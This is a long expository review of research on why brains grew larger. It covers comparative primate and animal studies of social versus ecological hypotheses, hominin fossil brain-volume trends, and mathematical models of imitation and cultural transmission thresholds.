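Powell and colleagues ran the same analysis on two large datasets, which shared brain measurements but had behavioural data compiled by different researchers. Home range was the most consistent predictor of brain size, and group size appeared in only two of the seven best models. When they limited both datasets to the same species, diet was the only significant predictor in one and home range was the only one in the other. The species, brain measurements and statistical method were identical, so the difference came entirely from the behavioural data.

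When Powell and colleagues used only the species in a collection of brain measurements that Heinz Stephan and colleagues published in 1981, their best models did include group size. Much of the evidence for the social-brain hypothesis comes from that collection, and Powell and colleagues suspect that its choice of species happens to favour the hypothesis.

Body size alone explained 77 percent of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73 percent in the other. Adding all five behavioural and ecological variables raised these figures to only 80 and 75 percent. The debate over food and social life therefore concerns a small share of the variation, and errors in the data can easily change how much of it is attributed to each.

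Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, tested how much the choice of predictors matters. Using data on 40 primate species, they fitted every possible combination of six predictors, always including female body weight, which gave 63 models for the whole brain and 63 for the neocortex. Each predictor appeared in 32 models of each kind, and the table shows in how many of these it was statistically significant.

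| Predictor | Whole brain | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fruit in diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Number of females in group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Life span | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Female age at maturity | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Reported innovations | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

A researcher who measured whole brains would probably conclude that fruit mattered, and one who measured the neocortex would conclude that female company mattered. Wartel and colleagues could also reverse both of DeCasien's main results. Fruit stopped being significant when they added newer data on diet and behaviour, and group size became significant when they used different brain measurements.

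Wartel and colleagues also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the prediction, based on primate brains, that people naturally live in groups of about 150. With more data and a correction for ancestry, the estimate fell to 22, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 0.000001 to about 310 million. They concluded that the evidence didn't justify singling out any of the hypotheses they had tested.

The disagreement depends partly on how researchers measure the brain. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life and cognition were mostly associated with absolute brain size and the neocortex, while diet and life history were associated with relative brain size. Different parts of the brain may have grown for different reasons. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* argues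 for comparing brains region by region because whole-brain size is too crude a measure. Healy and Rowe, in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, had raised similar doubts after reviewing more than 50 earlier analyses.

Better models of evolution haven't settled the matter either. Most of these studies assume that a brain adapts at once to a new diet or social system. Grabowski and colleagues instead modelled each species as moving gradually towards the brain size that suits its way of life. Across 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. Brains tended to grow after a change from solitary living, where one male's range overlaps those of several females, to groups in which both sexes have several mates. But larger groups were associated with slightly smaller brains, an effect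 that came entirely from lemurs and their relatives. *Why big brains?* also found support for both hypotheses in primates, where all its best models included diet, but in carnivores it found support only for the ecological hypothesis.

### Outside the primates

*Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found that a previously reported link between sociality and brain size in carnivores disappeared when the dog family was excluded. Bears and weasels mostly live alone but have large brains for their bodies. The study still found a link between sociality and the relative size of the cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex, so the result again depended on which part the researchers measured.

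Dunbar and Shultz say that brain size rises smoothly with group size mainly in monkeys and apes and in a few other groups, such as dolphins and elephants. In many other mammals and in birds, they find a difference in kind, with larger brains in species that form pairs than in those that mate with many partners. Birds that pair for life have larger brains than birds that choose a new mate each year. They argue that close bonds take thought, however many an animal has, while living in a large anonymous flock takes very little. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because large brains can support it whether they occur in large groups, as in monkeys, or in small ones, as in birds.

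Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences that confuse comparisons between species. Ma, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes*, studied a small cichlid from Lake Tanganyika that lives in empty snail shells. At one site the shells lie close together, and each fish has about six neighbours within half a metre. At another site 14 kilometres away the shells are scattered, and a fish usually has only its mate nearby. They filmed 17 fish and measured the brains of 43 others. Fish at the crowded site interacted about seven times as often and had brains about 17 percent larger at average body weight, although they fed at nearly the same rate as fish at the other site.

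Equal feeding rates make it less likely that the crowded fish had more energy for brain growth, though a peck might yield more food at one site than at the other. A larger problem is that the study compared only two populations, so any other difference between the sites could explain the result. Fish brains also change with experience, so crowding might enlarge a fish's brain as it grows, without any evolution.

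Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, though many live alone, breed once and soon die, and some eat their own kind. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species. Species in shallow water or on the sea floor had larger brains, but brain size did not vary with measures of sociality. The team had predicted this from a mathematical model in which solitary learning is most useful where food is rich but takes skill to obtain. They don't claim that habitat caused the larger brains, and shallow water might also contain more predators or more to see. But the result shows that large brains can evolve without a demanding social life.

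Tests of social skill are more direct than brain measurements. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 rhesus macaques with 40 Barbary macaques. The two species live in groups of similar size and structure, but rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and fight more fiercely, while Barbary macaques are more tolerant. If competition drives social intelligence, as Humphrey's account suggests, rhesus macaques should do better on such tests.

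In the first test, a person looked up to see whether the macaques would follow her gaze. In the second, the macaques and the person both watched fruit move into one of two boxes, and she sometimes then reached into the empty one. A monkey that expects people to act on what they have seen should look longer at that mistake. The third test was similar but concerned the person's goals. The species did about equally well on each test, but individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well on all three. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that fierce competition produces better social reasoning, although it includes only males and only one species of each kind.

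### Do primate brains grow in steps?

*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (Dunbar, 2026) reports a stepwise pattern that might seem to support thresholds. For 25 pairs of primates from the Stephan collection, Dunbar calculated whether the difference in brain size was larger or smaller than the difference in body size would predict, and plotted the result against the time since the two species split. Brain size tended to lag behind body size in recent splits and had caught up in older ones. In many monkeys and apes, it went on to exceed the expected value.

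Dunbar then used a clustering program to sort the pairs into five "grades", sets of points along roughly parallel lines at different heights. One grade contains only humans and chimpanzees, and another contains three pairs. He interprets the grades as a ratchet in which larger bodies first save energy, and some lineages then use it for larger brains and larger groups. The pairs whose brains had grown most relative to their bodies also differed most in group size, and fruit-eating seemed to supply the extra energy.

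The steps themselves are doubtful, because the program sorted the pairs by their distance from a single sloping line, which produces neat parallel bands even from smooth data. If the points were spread evenly above and below the line, cutting them into five equal bands would remove 96 percent of the scatter, because each band would have only a twenty-fifth of the original variance. Dunbar finds that the grades account for 89 percent of the variation, but smooth data would not have given much less. Even genuine steps in brain size could reflect changes in the animals' surroundings, as they may have in Eocene mammals.

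### Competing with rivals and finding food

The two hypotheses suggest different shapes of return, although this is an inference from how each is supposed to work and not something the regressions measure. Suppose an animal's success depends on how much cleverer it is than its companions. If *A* is its own ability, *Ā* the average in its group and *s* the benefit of each point of advantage, its fitness is:

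*W* = *W*₀ + *s*(*A* − *Ā*) − cost of the brain

An extra point is always worth *s*, whether the average is 10 or 1,000, so returns to the individual are steady. But when every animal gains a point, none gains an advantage, and they all have to feed larger brains. The race stops only when the burden of the next point reaches *s*. A species could keep getting cleverer this way for millions of years without becoming any better at finding food or escaping predators.

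In foraging, by contrast, returns to intelligence diminish if the food supply stays the same, because fewer foods are left to find. If a forest has 100 fruit trees and each improvement in memory halves the number an animal fails to find, the first improvement brings 50 trees, the second 25, the third about 12 and the fourth about 6. Returns can rise again if greater ability opens up a new food, such as nuts that an animal can crack only with a stone. They would then come in steps, with a flat stretch before each step if a half-learned skill is useless.

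Supporters of the social hypothesis disagree about whether social selection is an arms race. Dunbar and Shultz object that unchecked Machiavellian competition would break groups apart and doesn't explain why animals should stay in them. In their account, larger brains allow larger, safer groups. This benefit should level off once predators are no longer the main danger, much as the benefit of memory does when an animal knows nearly every tree. A social account can therefore predict diminishing returns too.

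Ecological problems are not always fixed either. The palaeontologist Harry Jerison found that the brains of carnivores and hoofed mammals grew in turn over geological time, as if predators and prey had each responded to the other. A deer's escape tactics work better against a wolf that is slower to anticipate them, so this contest has the same form as the equation for social rivals. It could also continue indefinitely, but here cleverness would directly help a species deal with its surroundings.

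An endless race toward larger brains should rarely reverse. Dunbar and Shultz say that brains have shrunk several times in hoofed mammals and carnivores but hardly ever in primates. They mention that marmosets and their relatives kept their brain size as their bodies became smaller. But Grabowski and colleagues place the largest downward shift in relative brain size in their primate tree near the origin of this family. If they are right, primate brains can also shrink relative to body size.

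Dunbar and Shultz also offer some direct evidence on whether returns to intelligence are steady or thresholded, but it is weak. Most primate species have no recorded foraging innovations and a few have many, which they compare to a phase transition. However, a species may have no recorded innovations because few people have watched it. They also say that across orangutans, chimpanzees and humans, social skill rises in a straight line with the size of the prefrontal cortex, while technical skill rises at best in steps. A straight line is hard to tell from a jump with only three species, one of them far from the other two.

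Their interpretation is still worth taking seriously because it would allow steady and thresholded returns in the same lineage. Social life might reward each small increase in intelligence, while technical skill appeared only as a by-product once the brain passed some minimum size. Social rewards would then sustain selection for intelligence even when better foraging alone brought little benefit. An observer who looked only at tools would see a threshold, although selection had favoured each increase in intelligence that led to it.

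Social life could have raised general intelligence only if social and technical problems draw on the same abilities. Dunbar and Shultz think they largely do, since choosing a grooming partner and choosing a fruit both involve comparing outcomes and holding back an impulse. Evidence from lemurs suggests otherwise. Ring-tailed lemurs live in larger groups than many of their relatives and are more sensitive to where others are looking, but Schwob and colleagues note that they do no better on tests of self-control or spatial memory. Social life seems to have improved their social skills but few other abilities.

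## Brain growth in the hominin fossils

Many extinct hominins had brains larger than the great apes' but smaller than ours, a range that includes no living primate. Hominins are the members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Researchers measure the volume inside hominin skulls, which in millilitres nearly equals the brain's mass in grams. The averages below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

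| Species | Approximate date (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (East Africa) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Asia) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
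| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 50,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 | over 500 |

The earliest hominins had brains no larger than those of chimpanzees, which average 405 millilitres. More than three million years later, the brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* was only about a tenth larger than the chimpanzee average. Most of the growth came in the last two million years.

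Living species alone don't show whether the gap between apes and humans is due to a fitness valley or to extinction, but hominin fossils help answer this. *Homo erectus* lived in Asia for about a million years with a brain roughly midway in size between a chimpanzee's and ours, so a brain of that size must have been worth its energy. Extinction therefore explains much of the gap. A narrower valley could still have lain just above some intermediate size. If so, a lineage would have stayed at that size for a long time before jumping to a larger one. Smooth growth would leave little room for a valley.

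Part of the growth came with larger bodies. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, predicted each hominin's brain size from its body mass, based on other primates. A typical primate with the body mass of a female *Australopithecus africanus* (30 kilograms) would have a brain of about 295 millilitres, and one with a woman's body mass (57 kilograms) would have a brain of about 438 millilitres. Larger bodies therefore account for about a 1.5-fold increase. Actual brain size increased 3.2-fold, from 464 to 1,478 millilitres, so it grew about 2.1-fold relative to the size predicted from body mass.

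*Competing models of hominin body size evolution*, which covers 386 specimens, also reports strong evidence that bodies became markedly heavier in later *Homo*. But the increases in brain and body size may be linked. Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, points out that some genes affect both, so selection for larger brains could have enlarged bodies as well. Correcting for body size would then hide some of the selection on brains.

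### Within species or with new ones

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested whether brains grew over the lifetime of each species or whether later species started with larger ones. They used 285 skulls, many with uncertain dates, species or body masses. To account for this, they built 1,000 versions of the data, each with values drawn from the plausible range, and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees.

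To separate the two kinds of growth, they split each skull's age into its species' average age and the skull's distance from that average. If a species has an average age of 800,000 years, a skull from 700,000 years ago is 100,000 years younger than average. They split body mass in the same way. Leaving out body mass and shared ancestry, which the full model includes, the equation is:

log(brain) = *a* + *b*₁ × (species' average age) + *b*₂ × (skull's age − species' average age)

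Here *b*₁ shows whether later species have larger brains, and *b*₂ shows whether later members of the same species do. Püschel and colleagues found clear growth within species but no significant trend between them. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size either, though it should have if brains grew mainly when new species formed.

The growth within species is a stronger result than the lack of a trend between species. The test for a trend between species depends on the number of species, which is far smaller than the number of skulls, so it could easily miss a real trend. Later species do have larger brains, but body mass and shared ancestry already account for most of those differences in the model.

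Some of the brain growth within species could still come from growing bodies, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no individual body mass. Püschel and colleagues gave these skulls random values from the range known for their species, and random values can't reproduce a real link between an individual's brain and its body. However, the team matched the values by period and region for the better-known species, and another way of filling in the missing masses gave similar results.

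Tattersall and colleagues compare averages and ranges without fitting a model, and they reach the opposite conclusion, that most increases came with new species. They see no consistent growth in African *Homo* between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago, then a leap when *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared. They suspect that competition between species drove the growth more than competition within them.

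The two sides disagree partly about which fossils belong to the same species. On Java, skulls from Sangiran, 1.3 to 1.0 million years old, have an average brain volume of 917 millilitres, while those from Ngandong, about 110,000 years old, average 1,148. If they all belong to *Homo erectus*, brain size grew by a quarter within that species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, the increase is evidence for growth between species.

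Neanderthals raise the same problem. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, classify the people who lived at Sima de los Huesos in Spain some 400,000 years ago as early Neanderthals. If so, Neanderthal brains grew from an average of 1,241 millilitres at Sima to between 1,600 and 1,700 in several skulls less than 100,000 years old. Tattersall and colleagues put the Sima people in a different species, and their Neanderthal average of 1,415 millilitres is much lower than that range because it includes smaller skulls.

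Püschel and colleagues randomly varied which species disputed skulls were assigned to across versions of the data, and they also tried merging some species. This addresses doubts about individual skulls, but not the possibility of species that nobody has recognised. A series of short-lived species, each with a larger brain than the last, would look like growth within one species if researchers gave them all the same name. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Du and colleagues that attributes most of the growth to change within lineages, with estimates from 64 to 88 percent depending on the number of species recognised.

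Better agreement on species may take a long time. *Evaluating Hominin Taxic Diversity in the African Middle Pleistocene* describes a continuing dispute, known as the "Muddle in the Middle", over how many species lived during a period crucial to the evolution of large brains. Even *Australopithecus africanus* may be more than one species. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* compares the child whose skull defined the species with the largest-brained adult assigned to it. The child had only 71 percent of the adult's brain volume, while chimpanzees of the same age have reached 92 percent of their adult brain volume.

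### Pauses and trends

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, avoided the dispute over names by treating the skulls as one broad lineage. He combined data from fourteen earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years, then compared the differences in brain size between skulls with the time separating them. If brains grow steadily, the difference is proportional to the time. In a random walk, it rises with the square root of the time, and in stasis, where brain size only fluctuates around a fixed value, it doesn't rise at all.

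Gingerich grouped the skulls into 100,000-year bins and found four phases. Brains stayed about the same size from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries are blurred, and the first period of growth may have begun as early as 2.3 million years ago.

The phases depend on the length of the bins. With bins of 50,000 years, the periods of growth look like random change. With bins of 200,000 years, the growth is clear but the pauses look random. Without bins, stasis dominates, while a single straight line through all the skulls makes the growth look steady. Gingerich chose 100,000 years because the dates are uncertain by roughly that much. This is a sensible choice, but better dates would justify shorter bins and might change the result.

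Ben-Dor and Barkai explain that a weak but persistent trend should look different over short and long periods. Suppose brain size rises by an average of 1 unit per step, but each step varies randomly by about 10 units. After 25 steps, the trend has added 25 units, while the random changes typically add or remove 50 (10 × √25). After 400 steps, the trend has added 400 units, while the random changes typically add or remove only about 200. Short pauses could therefore occur under constant pressure towards larger brains. This explanation works less well for Gingerich's first pause, which lasted more than a million years.

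Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, found even less sign of a steady trend. They compared six models of evolution using the shape and size of the braincase in 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. For the main change in shape along the line to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk received 96 percent of the statistical support and gradual directional selection less than 4 percent. For braincase size, stasis fit the data best.

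This is weaker evidence against Püschel and colleagues than it seems, because Hubbe and Harvati had only six groups of skulls along the line to *Homo sapiens* and five along the line to Neanderthals. A random walk through six groups has five steps, and all five will go up in one case out of 32, so such a short series can hardly distinguish a trend from chance. When they removed or merged groups in the Neanderthal line, models with a punctuated jump or a pull towards a best size did better. Their method also compares averages for whole groups, so it can't detect growth within a group. Selection that kept changing direction could also produce the pattern of a random walk, so finding that pattern doesn't show that brain size had no effect on fitness.

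### Did the growth speed up?

On a graph in millilitres, hominin brain growth gets steeper towards the present, as it would if brains grew at a constant percentage. Gingerich fitted a straight line to the logarithms of brain size, which amounts to growth of about 52 percent per million years. At that rate, a brain of 450 millilitres would reach about 680 after one million years, 1,030 after two and 1,570 after three. The gain per million years rises from 230 to 540 millilitres while the percentage stays the same. Growth accelerated in a more interesting sense only if the percentage itself rose.

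Miller and colleagues tested for acceleration by measuring how far each hominin species exceeded the brain size expected from its body mass. They compared four models with a score called AICc, on which lower is better:

| Model | AICc |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change with an upward trend | −23.4 |
| Accelerating change without a trend | −21.9 |
| Steady upward trend | −17.6 |
| Random change at a constant rate | −14.6 |

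By the usual conversion, the best model has about 18 times as much support as a steady trend, but only about twice as much as acceleration without a trend, so the evidence is stronger for acceleration than for a trend. Both results depend on averages for about ten species, and the models don't allow for variation within species. Errors in the averages make close relatives look more different than they are, which can look like a recent burst of evolution.

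Püschel and colleagues also report that brain growth accelerated, with faster growth within later species and the fastest in Neanderthals. But the model with this acceleration fitted worst of their four, scoring −888 compared with −939 to −954 for the others (lower is again better). It makes the growth rate change smoothly with the species' age, while the other three let each species have its own rate. Rates clearly differed between species, but it is less certain that they rose steadily over time.

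### Small, large and shrinking brains

Some hominins kept small brains long after their relatives had evolved large ones. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of about 426 millilitres some 100,000 years ago. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, with a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres. Gingerich leaves both out of his analysis, and Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either belongs in *Homo*. Püschel and colleagues found that these species made no substantial difference to their results. Still, their survival counts against the idea that a larger brain was a net benefit to every hominin.

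Brain volume may also be a poor guide to *Homo naledi*'s abilities. Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026), in *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, describe impressions inside its skulls that suggest a human-like arrangement in a part of the frontal lobe that is active in living people during speech and stone toolmaking. They also think *Homo naledi* deliberately took its dead deep into a cave, although other researchers dispute the claim that it buried them. If they are right, a better-organised brain may have brought a cognitive return that a graph of brain volume would not show.

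Neanderthals, by contrast, had brains about as large as ours. The brains of ten late Neanderthals average 1,567 millilitres, slightly more than those of late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Miller and colleagues estimate that Neanderthal brains were about 3.0 times the volume expected for their body size, compared with 3.4 times for *Homo sapiens*. If only our species crossed a threshold, that threshold can't have been simply a matter of brain volume.

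Human brains may have shrunk since the late Ice Age. The average size in Tattersall's table falls by 11 percent between then and today. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that symbolic thought, which they link to the invention of language, needed less brain tissue than the older way of thinking. But they date symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago, and their large-brained Ice Age people lived tens of thousands of years later, so the shrinkage would have had to come long after symbolic thought began.

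Researchers disagree about when the shrinkage happened. Some place it within the past 3,000 to 5,000 years and attribute it to growing populations, in which people could rely more on what others knew. Critics reanalysed part of the same data and found no reduction in that period, but the original team stands by its result. If brains did shrink that recently, they shrank while human technology was advancing quickly, which would mean that a society's abilities can grow while brain size falls.

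### More benefit or less cost

Changes in climate may have made larger brains more useful. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* (Shultz and Maslin, 2013) compared hominin skulls with evidence of ancient lakes in East Africa's Rift Valley. The study found that the largest jump in brain size, around 1.9 million years ago, came when deep lakes were repeatedly filling and drying up in at least five of the valley's seven main basins. Such rapid change might have favoured hominins that could adapt their behaviour, much as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts.

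However, later brain growth in Africa coincided with dry periods and few lakes, and Shultz and Maslin call the link between climate and brain size "less clear" than the link with new species and migrations. They measured the 80 percent jump in early *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived more than a million years earlier. The increase from *Homo habilis* is only about 40 percent. Gingerich found no simple match between his phases and the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour.

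Hominin brains grew very slowly on average. In Gingerich's series, they grew by one standard deviation, or about 10 percent, every 240,000 years, which is about 9,600 generations. If half the variation in brain size was heritable, the breeder's equation requires parents to have exceeded their generation's average by only 0.0002 standard deviations, or about 0.02 millilitres for a one-litre brain. Selection was probably much stronger at times and often reversed, but over the long run hominin brains can't have been far from the size at which the gains and losses from a larger brain balanced. The fossils therefore mostly show how that size changed.

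Rising returns to intelligence could have driven the growth in hominin brains. Miller et al. and Püschel et al. both say that accelerating growth fits a feedback in which larger brains led to richer culture or cleverer rivals, which then favoured still larger brains. A better food supply could also have driven growth by making each extra gram of brain easier to support, even if it was no more useful than before. Dunbar, who thinks fruit supplied the energy for larger primate brains, argues that hominins followed a similar path.

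Costs can produce accelerating growth even when returns diminish. Suppose an extra millilitre of brain brings a gain of 1,350/*B*, where *B* is the present volume, so each millilitre adds less than the one before. If every millilitre costs *c*, the brain stops growing when 1,350/*B* = *c*, which gives *B* = 1,350/*c*. Now let the cost fall in equal steps:

| Cost per millilitre | Brain size (ml) |
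|---|---|
| 3.0 | 450 |
| 2.5 | 540 |
| 2.0 | 675 |
| 1.5 | 900 |
| 1.0 | 1,350 |

Each increase is larger than the last, both in millilitres and as a percentage, although the benefit of brain tissue never changed. If the burden of each millilitre had stayed at 3 while its benefit tripled, the brain would have reached the same 1,350 millilitres. A brain well below its best size could also grow faster just because selection became stronger.

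Brains might even have grown without any direct selection for intelligence. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a mathematical model in which selection favours only fertility, and brain size increases because development links the two. The model produces the adult brain sizes of six *Homo* species, but the researchers chose some of its settings to match those sizes, which weakens the support this provides. In the model, Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* also reach their full brain size much too early. *Evolving a Field* discusses Antón and Kuzawa's proposal that flexible development in new conditions played an important part in the growth of large brains. Any of these processes could produce skulls of the same volume.

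## Mathematical models of how a threshold could arise

Mathematical models can show what would have to be true for a threshold to appear. Fossils show that hominin brains grew, but neither fossils nor models can show whether each increase in intelligence was as useful as the last. A modeller specifies how animals learn and how a larger brain helps and harms their fitness, then works out what natural selection would do. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* names two main hypotheses that could explain runaway growth in human brains. One is competition between social rivals. The other is cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone.

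### When there is little worth copying

Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, try to explain why so few animals accumulate culture when it is so useful to humans. They distinguish two ways of learning from others. A young monkey that follows its mother to certain trees may come to eat the same fruit without watching her eat. It still has to work out the skill for itself, so an improvement made by an unusually talented animal is lost when that animal dies. Cumulative culture seems to need observational learning, in which an animal acquires new behaviour by watching another perform it.

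In the first model, a skill adds *D* to fitness, and an animal working alone discovers it with probability *δ*. Imitators first watch members of the previous generation and copy the skill if they see it. Otherwise they discover it themselves with probability *δ*. The capacity to imitate reduces fitness by *K*, whether or not there is anything to copy. In each generation, the environment changes with probability *γ*, which makes the old skill useless.

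Suppose that copying a skill takes as much effort as discovering it, and that each imitator watches one other animal. A rare imitator then gains:

*δ*(1 − *γ*) × *D*(1 − *δ*)

The first factor, *δ*, is the chance that the animal it watches has the skill, and 1 − *γ* is the chance that the skill still works. The rest is the benefit of having the skill for certain instead of with probability *δ*. If *D* is 10, *δ* is 0.05 and *γ* is 0.01, the gain is 0.05 × 0.99 × 9.5, or about 0.47.

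Once imitation is common, the skill spreads and persists until the environment changes. The gain is the earlier figure divided by *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*δ*, which is 0.0595 in this example, so the gain is about 7.9. It rises because an imitator finds a skilled animal to copy 84 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. If the capacity to imitate reduces fitness by 2 units, selection removes it when it is rare but preserves it when it is common.

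This is also a fitness valley, but the same brain can be a disadvantage or an advantage depending on how many other animals can imitate. In the earlier valley, with four steps of brain growth, a brain of intermediate size was a disadvantage whatever other animals did.

The width of the valley depends on how many animals can discover the skill alone and how many others an imitator can watch. If half of all animals can discover the skill alone, imitation is worth only about twice as much when common as when rare. With ten animals to watch instead of one, the rare imitator in the example gains about 3.8 units, enough to outweigh a penalty of 2. Boyd and Richerson's conditions for imitation to persist cover only animals that watch one other animal, but a sociable species would probably face a much smaller barrier.

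Individuals can discover the whole skill in this model, so culture doesn't really accumulate. In Boyd and Richerson's second model, each animal improves its behaviour only slightly by its own learning, and imitators can start from what the previous generation achieved. When imitators are common, each can benefit from many generations of improvement, but a rare imitator benefits from one generation at most. The same barrier therefore appears, because the first imitators don't get the largest benefits of culture.

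Boyd and Richerson suggest that observational learning first evolved as a side effect of another ability, perhaps theory of mind, which is the ability to understand that others have their own beliefs and goals. Theory of mind may have evolved because it helped animals predict what their companions would do. Its benefits in social life could then have allowed a lineage to cross the fitness valley.

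Boyd and Richerson also doubt that intelligence and group life are enough for animals to learn by observation. Capuchin monkeys use tools, live in groups and scored high in Reader and colleagues' comparison of primates, yet laboratory evidence suggested that they don't learn this way. The argument would be weaker if imitation turned out to be widespread or to need little extra brain tissue. Boyd and Richerson acknowledge that researchers usually accept imitation in animals only after ruling out every other explanation, so it may be more common than it seems.

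### Steep rises and true thresholds

Transmission fidelity is the chance that one individual copies a skill correctly from another. Suppose a toolmaker teaches one apprentice, who later teaches one apprentice, and so on. If each lesson succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of lessons up to and including the first failure is:

1 / (1 − *p*)

That is 10 lessons at a fidelity of 0.90, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The number rises steeply but smoothly. Halving the failure rate always doubles it, and there is no level of fidelity at which the skill suddenly becomes safe.

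A true threshold appears when a skill can multiply. If each holder teaches *n* learners and each learner succeeds with probability *p* (the copying fidelity), an average of *np* learners succeed, and the skill can last only if *np* is greater than 1. A small improvement in fidelity can therefore decide whether the skill survives. With *n* = 1.2, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.85 raises *np* from 0.96 to 1.02. Starting from 100 holders, there would be about 13 after 50 generations at the lower fidelity and about 270 at the higher one.

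Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that a skill will last. If the number of successful learners follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.02, a skill that begins with one inventor has only about a 4 percent chance of lasting.

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, prove the same condition from the learner's side. In their model, *n* is the number of individuals each learner tries to copy, which they call cultural parents. While a skill is rare, this comes to the same thing as the number of learners per holder. If a share *x* of one generation has the skill, the share in the next is:

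1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*

With one cultural parent, the share shrinks to *px* each generation and the skill disappears unless copying is perfect. With two, it lasts if *p* is above 0.5. Solving the equation for two cultural parents gives the share of the population that has the skill in the long run:

| Fidelity | Share with the skill |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 0% |
| 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 56% |
| 0.70 | 82% |
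| 0.80 | 94% |

The threshold is real, since the skill can't last below it. Above it, the share of the population with the skill rises quickly but continuously from zero. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates every skill. Even so, in Enquist and colleagues' simulations of 30 to 100 individuals, a small increase in fidelity turned short-lived skills into almost permanent ones.

The threshold disappears if some individuals can invent the skill, because they keep reintroducing it. The threshold therefore matters most for skills that are hard to invent, including the products of cumulative culture. A skill can also survive poorer copying if it lengthens its holders' lives enough, but the benefit has to be large. With one cultural parent and a fidelity of 0.9, the skill must lengthen the time its holders can teach by more than 11 percent to survive. To stay in 90 percent of the population,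 it must lengthen that time by 111 percent.

Copying that accurate seems to be rare in animals. Birdsong is among the most accurately copied animal behaviours, and young birds hear several tutors many times, but Enquist and colleagues still report an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation.

Intelligence might raise *p*, but *n* depends on social life. A species could cross the threshold without becoming more intelligent if adults became more tolerant and let more of the young watch them. It could also fall below the threshold again if its groups broke up.

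### From lasting skills to accumulating ones

A skill can persist without improving. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, note that researchers have identified 39 traditions that are common in some chimpanzee populations and missing from others. Some chimpanzee skills may therefore have passed the threshold for persisting, but the evidence that chimpanzees build on them is limited and disputed.

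Lewis and Laland simulated this further step. Each culture begins with two simple traits and then goes through 5,000 events. In each event, the population invents a new trait, combines two existing ones, modifies one or loses one. There are only ten simple traits to invent, so most growth has to come from combining and modifying. Better traits are less likely to disappear. The rate of loss stands in for fidelity, because traits last longer when individuals copy them more accurately.

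Loss had the largest effect, accounting on its own for 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of how rich and complex the cultures became, compared with 30 percent for combination and 10 percent for modification. The rate of new inventions had no significant effect. Complex culture appeared only when losses made up half or less of all events, and there was much more of it at 40 percent than at 50 percent. Lewis and Laland describe this as a critical threshold.

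The position of this threshold follows from arithmetic. Every event that isn't a loss normally adds a trait, so if the loss rate is *r*, the number of traits changes by an average of (1 − *r*) − *r*, or 1 − 2*r*, per event. At 60 percent loss, traits disappear faster than they arise, and at 50 percent, gains and losses balance. At 40 percent, the population gains about 0.2 traits per event, or roughly 1,000 over the whole run, and at 45 percent it would gain about half as many. Lewis and Laland tested loss rates only in steps of 10 percentage points, which makes the change look more abrupt.

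Loss was still the most important factor when Lewis and Laland varied all the rates independently. That supports their main claim, but 50 percent isn't a biological constant. A more creative species could tolerate more losses, and nobody knows where real species fall on this scale. Lewis and Laland say there were no estimates of typical fidelity in different species, or even for different ways of learning.

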